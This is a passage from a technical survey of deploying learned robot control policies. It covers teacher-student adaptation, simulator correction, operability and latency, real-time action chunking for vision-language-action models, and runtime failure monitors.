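On the real robot, the adaptation module replaces the encoder. It updates the code ten times a second, while the base policy sends commands a hundred times a second. Both networks' weights stay fixed, and only the code changes. In other versions of teacher-student training, the student is a complete policy that learns to copy the teacher's actions. *PTLD* (2026), which applies teacher-student training to robot hands with touch sensors, describes both versions.

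Kumar and colleagues tested the method in simulation, with physical parameters drawn from slightly wider ranges than in training. The robot succeeded in 73.5% of runs when it estimated the code and 76.2% when it was given the true code. A policy trained with domain randomisation alone succeeded in 62.4%. A version that estimated the 17 physical parameters themselves succeeded in only 56.5%. Different combinations of parameters can affect the motion in the same way, so a policy can respond correctly without knowing their exact values.

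The real robot crossed an oily plastic sheet, with plastic over its feet, in 90% of runs. In one run that the team examined, the code changed when the robot began to slip and stayed changed while the floor was slippery. The robot also carried up to 12 kg with a high success rate, although training payloads never exceeded 6 kg. Adaptation can evidently work beyond the teacher's training range, but each indoor test had only five trials, and a heavy load is an easy case because it affects every step.

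Stairs were harder, and the robot got down a flight on a hiking trail in 70% of trials. Some of its failures followed sudden drops. Without a camera, it can register a drop only after a foot has gone over the edge. An estimate based on history always comes after the event, and that delay is acceptable when the robot is adjusting to a heavy bag but less so when it is stepping into a hole.

### What a student cannot copy

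Suppose a warehouse robot has to pass a pallet, and one side of the aisle has a loose floor plate that its sensors cannot detect. The teacher is given the plate's location and steers 30 degrees left or right to avoid it. The student receives the same sensor readings in both cases. If it is trained to minimise the squared difference from the teacher's steering, and the plate is equally often on either side, the error is lowest when it steers at the average, zero degrees, which takes the robot straight into the pallet.

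*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) notes that exact imitation may be impossible when the teacher relies on a fact that the student cannot infer from its history. The student then needs either an extra sensor or a response that is safe whatever that fact turns out to be, such as stopping. The teacher's training also limits what the student can copy. *ADEPT* (Yu, Xu and Liu, 2025), which trains robots to drive off-road, observes that a student's robustness depends on the teacher's performance and on the variety of environments it trains in.

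Marangola, Bronars and colleagues (2026), in *One Phase Is Enough*, measured how much performance a camera-guided robot arm can lose when its policy learns by copying a teacher. The teacher policy received the exact positions of the objects, while the student received only images and joint readings. They compared the student with a policy of the same design and computing budget that learned directly from images by reinforcement learning. Training the direct policy also used the simulator's hidden information, but only through a separate network that estimates returns and isn't needed after training.

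The student and the direct policy performed similarly within the training range. Outside it, the student's success rate fell by about 42% and the direct policy's by about 14%. These tests used objects four times heavier, more distant targets, altered camera views or pushes to the arm. When the real arm had to fit a peg into a hole with 2 mm of clearance, the student succeeded in 7 of 30 attempts and the direct policy in 20, although their success rates in simulation were 78.5% and 82.3%.

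A plausible reason is that a student trained to copy learns to resemble its teacher, whereas reinforcement learning rewards finishing the task. Training penalises the student only slightly for a small steering error, even one large enough to jam the peg. However, the evidence comes from the developers of the direct method, and each real-world result is for the best of three training runs. Their student also received no history, so the study doesn't show that rapid motor adaptation has the same weakness.

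### Giving the policy an explicit estimate

Iannotta and colleagues used the box-pushing task from the previous section to compare several ways of giving a policy information about its context. In each case, an estimator network takes recent transitions (each a state, the action taken and the state that followed) and produces a short list of numbers, which the policy receives as an extra input. Depending on the method, the estimator learns to make these numbers match the true masses and frictions, help another network predict the next state, or improve the policy's return.

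The table gives average success on the real robot over three training runs per method, with 60 attempts for each trained policy.

| What the estimator learns to do | Box weight centred | Centre of mass varied |
|---|---|---|
| No estimator (domain randomisation only) | 69% | 32% |
| Reproduce the true parameters | 71% | 33% |
| Help predict the next state | 78% | 48% |
| Improve the policy's return | 78% | 31% |

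The abstract's claim that context-aware policies did better than the baseline "across all settings" is too strong. When the centre of mass varied, two of the three methods had a lower average return than plain randomisation (−570 and −592, against −541). One of the three runs with the return-based estimator failed even in simulation, but the best of those runs succeeded in 63% of real attempts, more than any other policy. This method may therefore suit a team that has the resources to train several policies and discard the bad ones.

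In simulation with a varied centre of mass, a policy that received the true context succeeded in 95% of attempts, compared with 68% for plain randomisation and 78% for the best estimator. The estimator therefore achieved only about a third of the improvement over plain randomisation that the true context made possible. One likely difficulty is that an off-centre weight shows mainly in how the box turns, so the robot has to push the box before it can tell where to push.

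A longer history doesn't necessarily help. In a separate pendulum task, estimators using 10 transitions mostly did slightly better than those using 30. The team's explanation is that a policy with a long history window spends more of each run acting on an incomplete estimate.

### A faulty gyroscope

A damaged sensor can make a familiar context look like an unfamiliar one. In the first section's example, 3 mm of wear on the warehouse robot's left wheel turned it 34 degrees to the left over ten metres. At one metre per second, its gyroscope would read a turn of about 3.4 degrees a second, and an adaptive policy would correctly steer right to compensate. If the wheels are fine but the gyroscope has an error of exactly that size, the initial readings are the same, so the policy makes the same correction and steers the robot off course.

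Training with simulated sensor faults would help only if some other reading, such as a camera view of the aisle, distinguished a fault from a real physical change. Kumar and colleagues added no artificial noise to their simulator, so their results don't show how the adaptation module would respond to a bad sensor. A policy that ignores its history can't build up a false estimate of its own body, but a bad reading can still directly cause it to act wrongly.

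### Correcting the simulator

If a team has access to the real machine before deployment, it can measure the machine and correct the simulator. In system identification, engineers look for the physical parameters $\theta$ that make the simulator $f$ reproduce recorded motion:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{t} \left\| x_{t+1} - f(x_t, u_t; \theta) \right\|^2,$$

where $x_t$ is the recorded state and $u_t$ the command. Sobanbabu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning*, did this for the Go2, a four-legged robot, with a 4.7 kg load on its back. They cut the recordings into short clips and replayed the commands in many simulated robots at once, each with a different mass distribution and different motor properties. A search algorithm then concentrated on the values that matched best. After this first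 estimate, they calculated which movements would be most informative, recorded those on the real robot, and refined the values.

Training policies in the corrected simulator reduced their error on the real robot by 52% on a forward jump, 63% on a turning jump, 42% on following a commanded speed and 27% on holding a commanded tilt. With only the first set of recordings, the tilt error fell by just 4%, probably because the recorded movements revealed too little about the parameters that affect tilt.

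The team also tried wider randomisation, which increased the error by 75% on the forward jump and 40% on the turning jump, though it reduced the tilt error by 15%. For a precise movement on one known machine, measuring the machine seems far better than preparing for many machines. The tests may somewhat overstate the method's benefit, because the robot had no feedback about its position in the room. With that feedback, a policy could correct its drift and would depend less on an accurate model.

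The corrected model also has to have the right form. Real motors deliver less torque than the command calls for when the load is high, which the team represented as

$$\tau_{\text{motor}} = \kappa \tanh\left(\frac{\tau_{\text{command}}}{\kappa}\right).$$

With $\kappa$ at 20 newton metres, for instance, a commanded torque of 5 newton metres produces 4.9, but a command of 40 produces only 19.3. Using a separate $\kappa$ for each type of joint reduced the forward-jump error by 45%. A cruder correction, which scaled every torque by a constant, increased the error by 30%. A simulator fitted to measurements can therefore be less accurate than an uncorrected one if its equations cannot represent the motor's behaviour.

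When engineers don't know which equation is missing, they can train a *residual model*, which learns the difference between what the simulator predicts and what the real machine does. The best-known success is Swift, a racing drone that beat human champions in 2023. Its developers had fitted residual models of its sensing and flight to recordings from the real drone, then continued training with those corrections. Aljalbout and colleagues credit sim-to-real transfer with a key role in such victories. Racing is a favourable case because the drone flies the same track repeatedly and the recordings cover much of what it will meet. Sobanbabu and colleagues warn that residual models can overfit the tasks and movements on which they were trained.

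Since a robot's physical parameters drift with use, engineers have to repeat either kind of correction as part of maintaining the robot.

### Parameters that motion does not reveal

A simulator can match a recording perfectly with the wrong parameters. For example, the warehouse robot might have a mass $m$ of 100 kg and a drag $c$ of 20 newtons for every metre per second of speed. The force it needs is $F = ma + cv$, where $a$ is acceleration and $v$ is speed. If the acceleration in the recording is always half the speed, then $F = (m/2 + c)v = 70v$. A mass of 120 kg with a drag of 10 also gives $70v$, so the recording fits both. But at a steady 2 metres per second, the robot needs 40 newtons, and the second model predicts 20.

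Shin, Anilkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Informationally Decoupled Trajectory Design for Sim-to-Real System Identification*, choose movements that avoid this confusion. Their measure is based on how much of one parameter's effect the others could imitate. For the example above, with force as the measured quantity, it comes down to

$$1 - \frac{\left(\sum_t a_t v_t\right)^2}{\sum_t a_t^2\, \sum_t v_t^2}.$$

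The value is 0 when acceleration and speed are always in proportion, as in the bad recording, and 1 when the effects of mass and drag are fully separate. Driving faster doesn't help if the proportion stays the same. Alternating between pulling away from rest, where drag has little effect, and cruising, where mass has little effect, raises the value.

A legged robot has dozens of such parameters, so no single movement isolates them all. Shin and colleagues divide a ten-second run into five segments and score each parameter by the segment that isolates it best. They search for commands that maximise the sum of the logarithms of these scores, which heavily penalises any parameter that no segment isolates.

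On a simulated Go2 with 50 unknown parameters, the average error in the estimates was 7.3% of the search range, compared with 10.3% for the method of Sobanbabu and colleagues. Policies retrained on the estimates fell in 0.7% of runs, compared with 1.8% for the older method, 2.6% for estimates from ordinary walking and 22.4% with no identification. Even estimates from ordinary walking therefore gave most of the reduction in falls. The target robot was simulated, so some setting of the 50 parameters would have reproduced it exactly.

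On a real K1, a small humanoid robot, the new method reduced prediction error by 14.4%, compared with 11.9% for ordinary movements and 10.0% for the older method. The team reports only limited improvement in control, possibly because too few of the robot's parameters can be inferred from its own sensors.

Rapid motor adaptation partly avoids this problem because its code doesn't have to separate mass from drag as long as the policy acts correctly. But if two contexts have looked the same for the last half-second and require different actions next, the module cannot distinguish them. The robot would have to make a movement whose effects differ between them, which an ordinary reward may not encourage.

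### Training on the machine itself

Further training on the real machine avoids simulator errors, but the robot then makes its mistakes on real hardware. Kumar and colleagues cite an earlier adaptation method that needed 50 real episodes of 5 to 10 seconds, or about 4 to 8 minutes of walking. They argue that even 3 to 5 minutes may be impractical on rocky ground, because a robot that cannot yet walk there would fall repeatedly and damage itself.

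They also tested this kind of adaptation in simulation, using 40,000 steps of experience (nearly seven minutes at 100 steps a second) to tune the eight-number code. The robot then succeeded in 41.7% of runs, compared with 52.1% without adaptation. But the physical conditions changed about once a second on average, so a method that takes minutes had little chance of keeping up. It could still be useful for a change that lasts, such as a move to a warehouse with a polished floor.

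Further training also risks *forgetting*, because it alters the network weights that produce the old behaviour. A robot that practises only on polished floors may get worse on concrete. Teams can reduce the risk by mixing old conditions into the new training, and they need to repeat the old tests afterwards. Rapid motor adaptation avoids this problem because its weights stay fixed and only the code changes.

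The training method may also matter. Marangola and colleagues cite studies in which large pretrained models kept more of their earlier abilities after reinforcement learning than after supervised training on examples. The same may not hold for a walking policy that practises on one real robot.

### Pretraining on other robots and images

Broad pretraining needs no information about the particular site. Developers train a model on data from many places and tasks, and often many robots, hoping that a new place will resemble something in that data. Physical Intelligence reported in 2025 that its π0.5 model could control robots cleaning kitchens and bedrooms in homes absent from its training data.

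Independent evidence is less encouraging, though it comes from simulation. π0, an earlier model from the same company, was among the models that did badly in Fei and colleagues' moved-camera test. Its final training on tasks filmed from fixed viewpoints may have undone some of the benefit of its broader earlier training. To find out what pretraining adds, testers would have to compare the same model with and without it.

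Marangola and colleagues compared seven networks that turn camera images into features for the policy. All seven were pretrained on large image collections, and the researchers kept their weights frozen while the policy learned to insert a peg. Policies using the best three networks succeeded in 82%, 73% and 73% of simulated attempts, and in 20, 1 and 3 of 30 attempts on the real arm. The first two of these networks came from the same family of pretrained models, DINOv3, but had different internal designs. Broad pretraining was therefore not enough to make a policy work outside the simulator, and the simulated scores were little indication of how badly two of the three would do.

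The same study contains a possible case of forgetting. When the image network kept learning during teacher-student training, the policy's success rate on the peg task fell only slightly in simulation, from 78.5% to 74.6%, but its real successes fell from 7 to 2 out of 30. Training on simulated images may have overwritten features that the network had learned from photographs. Less practice at the task could also explain the drop, because updating the image network is slow and both versions had the same amount of computation, so the one that kept learning probably practised less.

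## What makes a policy operable, and can it keep up with the machine?

A policy that copes with every floor and payload can still be hard to run if its commands reach the motors too late or the people on site can't control it. Both are problems of operability, a term borrowed from software quality and process engineering, two fields that use it differently.

### Two meanings of operability

The ISO/IEC 25010 standard on software and computer product quality defines operability as having functions and attributes that make a product "easy to operate and control" (ISO/IEC, 2023). The standard groups operability with ease of learning and protection against user errors under interaction capability, but places response time under performance efficiency. A robot with an excellent control panel could therefore count as operable in this sense even if its policy reacts half a second late.

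Standard 25059, also from ISO/IEC (2023), covers AI systems and adds two related qualities. *User controllability* is how well a user can intervene appropriately and in time. *Intervenability* is how well an operator can intervene in time to prevent harm. This requires a way to observe the system's state and move the system from an unsafe state to a safe one. The standard describes intervenability as more fundamental than operability, which it associates with the user interface. On the warehouse robot, a screen that explains why the robot stopped would improve operability, while a brake that still works when the screen has frozen would improve intervenability. How soon counts as "in time" depends on the machine. A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels another 1.5 metres during a one-second wait for the brake.

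A second edition of 25059 is in preparation. The draft, *prEN ISO/IEC 25059* from the European standards committee CEN, keeps both definitions and lists intervenability under security. Voting ran from December 2025 to March 2026. In June 2026 ISO still listed it as a draft with voting closed, although *ISO 25059*, a page on the software architecture site arc42, refers to a final draft.

Process engineers ask a more basic question, which is whether a plant can reach the desired outputs at all within the limits of its valves, pumps and heaters. Vinson and Georgakis, in *A new measure of process output controllability* (2000), proposed a way to measure this. Lima and Georgakis (2006), in *Operability of Multivariable Non-Square Systems*, give Vinson's definition: a process is operable if its available inputs can meet the performance requirements, despite the expected disturbances and without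 breaking any constraint. The *operability index* is the share of the desired outputs that is achievable,

$$\text{OI} = \frac{\mu(\text{AOS} \cap \text{DOS})}{\mu(\text{DOS})},$$

where DOS is the set of desired outputs, AOS is the set of outputs that the available inputs can produce, and $\mu$ measures the size of a set, such as its area. An index of 1 means that every desired output is within reach.

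The warehouse robot is a simple constructed example. Its inputs are the speeds of its two wheels, each limited to 1.5 metres per second in either direction, and its outputs are forward speed and turning rate. The owner wants the robot to combine any forward speed from 0 to 1.5 metres per second with any turning rate up to 2 radians per second either way. At full forward speed both wheels are at their limit, so the robot can't turn without slowing down. With the wheels half a metre apart, it can reach five sixths of the desired combinations, an index of 0.83. If a heavy load reduces the top wheel speed to 1.2 metres per second, the index falls to 0.63.

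No amount of training would raise either figure. Similarly, Lima and Georgakis argue that once a plant's design is fixed, no control method can overcome its limits. CODES Group's *Process Operability Overview* explains that engineers therefore use the index early, while they can still change the design. For a robotics team, it helps to separate the policy's failures from the machine's.

The index has to change when a system has more outputs than inputs. With one input and two outputs, the achievable combinations lie on a line, which has no area, so the formula would give zero even for a plant that works well. Lima and Georgakis studied this problem on a chemical reactor with four adjustable inputs and nine outputs. They require only that some outputs stay within a range. They calculate the narrowest ranges that the inputs can maintain under the expected disturbances, then check whether the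 permitted ranges cover them. In one two-output example, the permitted ranges were wide enough at first, but not after the team tripled the disturbance.

These calculations use steady states, so they show which speeds the robot can hold but not how quickly it can reach them.

### Nine challenges from 2020

*An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) lists nine obstacles to practical use. The right-hand column of the table shows the requirement each obstacle affects most.

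| Challenge | Main requirement affected |
|---|---|
| Learning on a live system from few attempts | Adaptation after deployment |
| Delays in sensors, actuators or rewards | Keeping up with the machine |
| Large numbers of inputs and outputs | Training effort |
| Constraints that the system should rarely or never break | Staying within the machine's limits |
| Hidden or changing conditions | Robustness and adaptation |
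| Several goals, or badly specified ones | Stating what the operator wants |
| Producing actions quickly enough | Keeping up with the machine |
| Learning from recorded logs | Training without access to the machine |
| Policies that operators can understand | Ease of operation and control |

Only the last challenge is mainly about operators, and it is the only one the team did not formally define or test in an experiment. The list does not include stopping and restarting a system. The paper discusses safety watchdogs, which are separate controllers that override unsafe commands, and warns that a policy that isn't given the constraints may come to rely on these watchdogs.

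Since 2020, fast parallel simulation has made the first challenge less pressing for walking robots, because most attempts no longer involve the real machine. But producing actions quickly has become harder for robots controlled by large pretrained models.

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues studied delays by training two algorithms on four simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and walking with a simple two-legged body, a four-legged robot and a humanoid. They delayed observations or actions by up to 20 steps and rewards by up to 100. Performance fell as the delays grew, and late observations did about as much harm as late actions. Rewards generally had to be about 100 steps late before performance fell significantly, though the humanoid was more sensitive. Late rewards matter only during training, so the results for observations and actions are more relevant to a deployed policy.

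The policies trained with the delays in place, so the losses weren't simply due to unfamiliar conditions. But the team counted delay in steps, and twenty steps last 400 milliseconds on a robot that receives 50 commands a second and 40 milliseconds on one that receives 500. The results therefore don't show how long a delay any particular machine can tolerate.

In another test, the policies had to repeat each action for several steps, as if the computer were too slow to produce a new one each time. Performance again tended to fall, but the four-legged robot tolerated repetition better than the cart did, despite having 12 outputs to the cart's one. The authors attribute this to the robot's natural stability. How fast a policy must run therefore seems to depend less on the machine's complexity than on how quickly the machine becomes unstable without a new command.

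### From sensor to motor

*Latency* is the time between a sensor reading and the action that depends on it. The latency budget below is a made-up example for the warehouse robot, which receives 50 commands a second, so each control cycle lasts 20 milliseconds.

| Stage | Usual time | Slowest time |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor takes and sends a reading | 4 ms | 5 ms |
| Computer assembles the observation | 1 ms | 2 ms |
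| Network calculates the action | 5 ms | 9 ms |
| Computer checks the command and sends it | 2 ms | 6 ms |
| Motors build up torque | 5 ms | 6 ms |
| Total | 17 ms | 28 ms |

At 1.5 metres per second, the robot travels 2.6 cm during the usual latency and 4.2 cm during the slowest. If a person steps out just after a reading, up to 20 milliseconds pass before the next one, so the slowest response takes 48 milliseconds in total, during which the robot travels 7 cm.

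The slowest total latency is longer than a cycle, but the robot can still receive 50 commands a second because the sensor can take a new reading while the motors act on the previous command. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues distinguish latency from *throughput*, the number of observations a system can process per second. Adding computers can raise throughput, but it doesn't make any single command arrive sooner.

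The three computer stages take at most 17 of the 20 milliseconds. A larger network that needed another 4 milliseconds would still meet the deadline in a typical cycle but miss it in the slowest cycles. Teams therefore have to time the policy on the robot's own computer, with all its other software running, and record the slowest cycles as well as the average.

### Why the policy needs its past commands

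Delay breaks the Markov assumption that the present state and action are enough to predict what happens next. If a command takes effect $d$ cycles late, the next state follows

$$s_{t+1} \sim T(\cdot \mid s_t, a_{t-d}),$$

which depends on an earlier command that the present state doesn't include. Two moments can look identical to the policy and lead to different results, because different commands are on their way to the motors.

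Suppose the robot points 6 degrees too far left and each correction takes effect only after two further cycles. A policy that uses only the current heading orders a 6-degree turn to the right. The next two readings still show an error of 6 degrees, so it orders the same turn twice more. All three turns then take effect, and the robot ends up 12 degrees too far right.

The remedy is to include the commands that have not yet taken effect:

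$$x_t = (s_t,\, a_{t-d},\, \ldots,\, a_{t-1}).$$

This longer state is Markov again because it contains the command that will act next, and each new command joins the end of the list as the oldest one leaves it. At the second reading, the policy can subtract the pending 6-degree turn from the 6-degree error and order no further turn. Smaller corrections would also avoid the overshoot, but the robot would take longer to straighten out.

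The same list helps when the delay is in the sensor instead of the motor. The policy can estimate the present state from the old reading and the commands issued since. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues cite Hester and Stone, who used recent history this way for a robot vehicle with slow brakes. The catamaran's policy also received its last two commands.

But past commands don't show whether someone has pushed the robot since the last available reading. The list of commands also has to be long enough to cover the delay. A robot with 12 joints, 50 commands a second and a delay of 100 milliseconds needs five past commands, or 60 extra numbers.

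### Late and missing commands

Delays on real machines also vary from cycle to cycle, which engineers call *jitter*. At 50 commands a second, a robot that misses one deadline in a thousand misses 180 an hour. When a command is late, the motors usually repeat the previous one, as in the action repetition test. One repeated command is probably harmless, but ten in a row last 200 milliseconds, long enough for the warehouse robot to travel 30 cm on an old instruction. The longest run of missed deadlines is therefore more informative than their average rate.

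Irregular timing can also corrupt the observations. If software calculates speed from two positions and assumes they are 10 milliseconds apart when the true interval is 15, the speed comes out 50% too high. Timestamping each reading fixes this calculation and shows when a reading is too old to use. Training with variable timing helps the policy itself, as it did in Peng and colleagues' puck-pushing study.

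A frozen sensor is harder to notice, because it can keep sending the same value with a new timestamp. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues simulated stuck sensors, which repeated one value, and dropped sensors, which sent a default value. Both faults significantly lowered performance.

### Commands the motors cannot carry out

An actuator *saturates* when a command exceeds what it can deliver. For example, if the policy commands the warehouse robot to drive forward at 1.5 metres per second while turning left at 1 radian per second, the left wheel needs 1.25 metres per second and the right needs 1.75, but the right can reach only 1.5. If the motor controller cuts that wheel's command to the limit, the robot turns at half the requested rate and the radius of its curve grows from 1.5 to 2.75 metres, so it may hit a shelf. Slowing both wheels in proportion keeps the original curve at a lower speed.

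A *rate limit* restricts how fast a command can change. If the largest permitted change is $r$ per second and a cycle lasts $\Delta t$, the motor receives

$$u_t = \text{clip}\big(a_t,\; u_{t-1} - r\,\Delta t,\; u_{t-1} + r\,\Delta t\big),$$

which means the requested command $a_t$, moved to the nearest value within the permitted change. The next command the motor receives depends on $u_{t-1}$, so the rate limit, like a delay, adds something to the state that the policy has to know. The policy should receive the command that the motor controller applied, which may differ from the one it requested. Otherwise, an adaptive policy may respond to a motor limit as if the floor were slippery. The simulator needs the same limits, as the catamaran's missing rate limit showed.

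Designers can also build in the limit by having the policy output a bounded change to a setting instead of an absolute value. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (Anzalone, 2026) describes a policy that adjusts magnet settings this way at the ARES particle accelerator in Hamburg. Changes suit these magnets because the field at a given setting depends partly on earlier settings.

### Jerky commands

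Commands that stay within every limit can still damage a machine if they reverse rapidly. The reversals drive gear teeth across the free play between them, heat the motors and shake the frame. Ordinary simulators don't model wear, so a policy's commands can oscillate throughout training without penalty. The damage appears only on the hardware, as with the broken wheel in Xu and Tran's study.

The usual remedy is to add a smoothness penalty to the reward:

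$$r^{\text{smooth}}_t = -\lambda_1 \|a_t - a_{t-1}\|^2 - \lambda_2 \|a_t - 2a_{t-1} + a_{t-2}\|^2.$$

The first term penalises changes between consecutive commands, and the second penalises changes in the rate of change. Squaring penalises one large jump more than several small steps of the same total size. Moving a command from −1 to 1 in a single cycle adds $4\lambda_1$ under the first term, while spreading the move evenly over ten cycles adds $0.4\lambda_1$. The second term penalises trembling but is zero while a command changes steadily.

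If the weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are too large, the policy may move too gently to catch itself when it stumbles. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they rewarded policies for respecting constraints, including those on joint speed and foot force. A small weight on the constraints soon reduced the number of violations, but too large a weight quickly lowered performance on the task. They recommend tracking each part of the reward separately, because the total can hide this trade-off.

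A filter that smooths the commands after the policy has chosen them is an alternative. A common one is

$$\tilde{a}_t = \eta\, a_t + (1-\eta)\, \tilde{a}_{t-1},$$

which mixes each new command with the previous filtered one. With $\eta$ at 0.2, the output trails a steadily changing command by four cycles. On the warehouse robot that is 80 milliseconds, more than the whole latency budget. If a team adds the filter only after training, the policy faces a delay it has never experienced, so the filter should be in the simulator too.

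### Models that take longer than a cycle

A small walking policy easily finishes within a control cycle, but vision-language-action models often can't. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) gives delays for two of them. π0, with 3 billion parameters, is meant to send a command every 20 milliseconds, but on an RTX 4090 it needs 46 milliseconds to process its inputs before it starts generating actions. OpenVLA, with 7 billion parameters, took 321 milliseconds on an A100 data-centre processor, or about 16 of those 20-millisecond cycles, even after a team had optimised it for speed. Running the model on a separate computer adds network time, which for π0 is 13 milliseconds over a wired connection in ideal conditions.

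Most such models therefore use *action chunking*. Each time the model runs, it outputs a chunk of $H$ future actions, and the robot carries out the first $s$ of them before using a new chunk. Often $s$ is about half of $H$. If a model takes $\delta$ milliseconds and a cycle lasts $\Delta t$, the delay in whole cycles is

$$d = \lfloor \delta / \Delta t \rfloor.$$

*Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) includes network time in this delay and considers a delay of zero practically unattainable.

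The simplest approach is to let the robot finish its $s$ actions and wait for the next chunk. The pauses slow the robot down and make its motion differ from the demonstrations it learned from. Calculating the next chunk while the robot is still moving removes the pauses, but the new chunk may not fit the old one. For example, the old chunk may take the arm over an obstacle and the new one under it. Switching between them causes a violent jerk, and averaging them may send the arm straight into the obstacle.

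### Real-time chunking, step by step

*Real-time chunking*, the method of Black and colleagues, makes the new chunk continue the movement already under way. It treats the problem like repairing a picture with a missing section, where the new part has to match what remains. The method works as follows:

1. While the robot carries out the current chunk, a background program takes the latest observation and starts generating the next one. It predicts the delay $d$ from recent delays.
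2. The robot will have completed $d$ more actions before the new chunk is ready. The program therefore fixes the first $d$ actions of the new chunk to the ones the robot is about to carry out.
3. It generates the remaining actions to fit both that fixed beginning and the new observation. The actions that overlap with the rest of the old chunk stay close to it at first, then have more and more freedom to change.
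4. When the new chunk is ready, the robot switches to it at the matching action, and the process starts again.

The models in question generate a chunk by *flow matching*. They start with random numbers and turn them into a usable sequence of actions in $n$ small steps,

$$\mathbf{A}^{\tau + 1/n} = \mathbf{A}^{\tau} + \tfrac{1}{n}\, \mathbf{v}(\mathbf{A}^{\tau}, \mathbf{o}, \tau),$$

where $\mathbf{o}$ is the observation, $\tau$ runs from 0 to 1 and $\mathbf{v}$ is the trained network. At each step, real-time chunking estimates what the finished chunk will be, compares it with the old chunk, and adds a correction that reduces the difference. The weight of action $i$ in this comparison is

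$$W_i = \begin{cases} 1 & i < d \\ c_i\, \dfrac{e^{c_i} - 1}{e - 1} & d \le i < H - s \\ 0 & i \ge H - s \end{cases} \qquad c_i = \frac{H - s - i}{H - s - d + 1}.$$

With a chunk of 16 actions, a delay of $d = 4$ and $s = 5$, the first four actions have a weight of 1. The next seven overlap with the old plan but can still change, and their weights fall from 0.71 to 0.01, with a middle value of 0.19. The last five are entirely new. Black and colleagues found that fixing only the first $d$ actions was often not enough, because the chunk could still switch to a different plan just after them, particularly when $d$ was small. They also had to cap the size of the correction because the method became unstable with the few steps that robot control usually allows.

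Real-time chunking needs no retraining, but it works only with models that generate actions by flow matching or diffusion. The correction adds some computation to each step. The delay can't exceed half the chunk, because $s$ must be at least $d$ and at most $H - d$.

### What chunking achieves

Standard simulated tasks change too slowly to test real-time chunking properly, so Black and colleagues built 12 fast-moving ones. They also tested it on six tasks with a real two-armed robot controlled by π0.5. The robot could light a match with delays of over 300 milliseconds, more than 30% of the length of a chunk. It made the same movements 20% faster than when it waited for each chunk, and more smoothly than with the competing methods. In simulation, real-time chunking did better than Bidirectional Decoding, which selects from several candidate chunks and needs much more computation. These results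 come from the method's three developers, who all work at Physical Intelligence, the company behind π0.5.

The paper calls the method "uniquely robust" to delay, which is reasonable for smoothness and speed, but the robot still reacts late. Suppose it receives 50 commands a second, starts a new chunk every 25 actions, and has a delay of 15 cycles. If someone moves a cup just after the model receives an image, 25 cycles pass before the next image and another 15 before the robot can act on it, a total of 0.8 seconds. Over that time, a person reaching across the table is hard to predict, unlike a match in the robot's own grip.

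Later methods build on real-time chunking. *Action-Prior Denoising for Smooth Real-Time Chunking* (2026) cites a follow-up by Black and three colleagues, *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking*. Judging by its title, the follow-up conditions the model on earlier actions during training.

A faster model would react sooner, but Black and colleagues point out that the reaction time can't fall below the time for one pass through the network. Some developers instead split the model into a large, slow part that plans and a small, fast part that controls the motors. The small part can respond between plans, but its size limits what it can do, and the two parts need their own training procedure.

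### Control in microseconds

Some systems at particle accelerators must respond much faster than a robot's controller. Anzalone notes that orbit feedback at the Large Hadron Collider runs at tens of cycles a second, comparable to a robot, but the first-stage system that selects which collisions to record has to decide within microseconds. An ordinary processor takes milliseconds to run a neural network, which is fast enough for tuning with corrections seconds apart, but not for the fastest loops.

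For those, engineers can use a *field-programmable gate array* (FPGA), a chip whose circuits they configure for one task. A tool called hls4ml translates a trained network into a circuit design that can produce an answer in nanoseconds to microseconds. An answer in one microsecond is about 300,000 times faster than one from the optimised OpenVLA. The timing can also be very regular, because the network has its own circuits and doesn't share a processor with other programs.

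This speed depends on using a small network for a narrow task. An accelerator controller may receive a few measurements and adjust a few settings, while OpenVLA processes camera images and written instructions with billions of parameters. No current technique can run a model of that size fast enough for microsecond control.

The evidence is also preliminary. In the example Anzalone gives, St. John and colleagues put a trained controller for Fermilab's Booster accelerator on such a chip and tested it on a bench. The test supports the claim that the chip is fast enough, but doesn't show that the controller would improve a live beam. Fitting a network on the chip also usually means rounding its numbers, so engineers have to check that the rounded version still behaves like the original each time they train the network.

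## Can people supervise, stop and maintain the policy?

A policy can send every command on time and still send the wrong one, so a machine in service also needs a monitor that looks for signs of trouble, a simpler controller or a person to take over, and a routine for updating the policy as the machine changes.

### What a monitor can watch

A neural network produces a command for any input, even a blank image, so the command alone rarely shows that something is wrong. A *runtime monitor* is a separate program that checks for signs of failure while the machine is running.

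Some monitors score how unfamiliar the input is, for example by comparing the camera image with the most similar training images. For a warehouse robot, skylights in a new building would raise the score, but so would a new poster that has no effect on its driving. If a bin slid off the back of the robot, out of the camera's view, the score would stay low.

Other monitors predict each sensor reading from the previous reading and the command, then measure the error. For example, if the wheels are turning but the camera view isn't changing, the robot is probably stuck. Slow wear is harder to catch this way, because it may never cause a large error in any single step.

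A robot that keeps circling the same pallet could pass both tests, since its surroundings are familiar and its motion is predictable. To catch this, a monitor has to track progress on the task. The thesis *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes Sentinel, which checks both the policy's consistency and its progress. The consistency check looks for conflicts between successive plans, the problem that real-time chunking addresses. A policy that keeps making the same mistake would pass this check, so Sentinel also gives video of the robot to a vision-language model and asks about the robot's progress.

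These methods mostly assess what has already happened. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) adds a forecast. One network learns from successful and failed runs to recognise trouble in the current image, and another predicts how the scene will look after the proposed action. *ReAP* reports a good balance between accuracy and early warning. Because the monitor learns from recorded failures, it may do worse on kinds of failure missing from the recordings.

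### The false-alarm problem

A monitor turns everything observed up to time $t$, written $\tau_t$, into a score $s(\tau_t)$, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold $\delta$. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) defines the detection time as the first moment when this happens:

$$T_\delta = \inf\{t \mid s(\tau_t) > \delta\}.$$

For runs that last $H$ steps, it judges a monitor by two quantities:

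$$\text{FPR} = P(T_\delta \le H \mid \text{success}), \qquad \text{DetectTime} = \mathbb{E}[T_\delta \mid \text{failure},\ T_\delta \le H].$$

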